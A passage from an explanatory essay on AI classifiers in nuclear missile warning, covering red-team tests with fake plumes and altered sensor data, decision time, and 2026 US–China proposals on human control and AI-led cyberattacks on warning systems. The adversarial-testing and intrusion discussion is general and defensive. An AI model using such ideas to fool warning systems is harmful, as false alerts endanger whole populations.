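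Engineers could have a separate team try to fool the model with fake plumes, altered sensor data, sunlit clouds and recordings of exercises. They should count missed launches as well as false alarms, because a model that rejects everything unusual will also reject an unusual attack. They should keep the tests off the live system, since test data on a working display caused the 1979 false alarm.

If a model handles 3,000 test inputs without a mistake, its error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but only for inputs of the same kind. An opponent will search for an input that causes a mistake, and can use it at the worst moment. The tests therefore protect better against errors with natural causes than against a skilled attacker.

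More decision time helps with almost every kind of error. In the earlier example, extending the deadline from 10 to 20 minutes would cut the share of false alarms still unresolved from about 1 in 150 to about 1 in 22,000.

A country that launches on warning cannot simply add those ten minutes. In Blair's timeline, American missiles leave their silos only minutes before the first Russian warheads land, so after a ten-minute delay many of the silos would already be under attack. To gain that time, a country has to accept that it may lose its silo-based missiles and has to rely on submarines or mobile launchers to retaliate.

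In an Arms Control Association article, Kimball urges nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Leaders in Moscow and Beijing could object that American policy makes waiting to retaliate more dangerous for them. In January 2025 Trump announced a large expansion of air and missile defences, now called Golden Dome. A country that expects to have fewer missiles left after an attack has more reason to fear that such defences would stop them.

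### The 2026 proposals and their critics

Jiang's hotline was one of several ideas that he and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution published in September 2026. Both had taken part in a US–China dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Neither government has publicly endorsed their proposals.

Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from making decisions on nuclear use or attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. These rules bear more directly on missile warning than the leaders' pledges do, because an intrusion into a warning network could blind it or plant false signs of an attack.

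Sisson's rule that only people may start cyberattacks on warning systems would still permit a person to order one. If both countries adopt the rule, a country that discovers an attack could also have more reason to think that its rival's leaders ordered it, even when a malfunction caused it. The rule therefore needs something like Jiang's hotline, so that the rival can report the malfunction quickly. A ban on all cyberattacks against warning systems would be simpler, but governments may be unwilling to give up the option of attacking satellites and networks that also support conventional forces.

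Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. According to Saalman, the United States applies "human control" to nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" to conventional weapons, which could cause confusion over weapons that can carry either kind of warhead. For missile warning, a useful definition would have to specify what officers see, whether they can cancel an alert, and how long they have to do so.

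Politics may be a larger obstacle than definitions. China argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the American president opposes global rules. Several agencies in Washington share responsibility for AI, whereas in China's foreign ministry the department that handles nuclear arms control also handles AI.

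Kimball would ideally like a binding agreement among the major nuclear-armed states to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Perry World House doubts that Cold War-style treaties will work among three nuclear powers with unresolved disputes, and notes that domestic politics could block ratification. It is more hopeful about smaller agreements on AI and nuclear weapons, partly because concern about AI has created momentum that ordinary arms control lacks.

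Critics often object that AI changes too fast for any agreement to remain useful. Perry World House replies that the pace at which armed forces can absorb a technology matters more, and that this is much slower. This argument is persuasive for large changes to command systems but less so for a small classifier, which engineers could add in a routine upgrade. An agreement on procedures, such as always showing officers each sensor's assessment separately, would probably last longer than one that named particular kinds of model.

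The AI dialogue and the incident channel involve only the United States and China. The three-way dialogue announced in Shenzhen also includes Russia, but it has no stated AI agenda. Launch notices would be a practical subject for that dialogue, because Russia already has separate agreements with the United States and China to exchange them.
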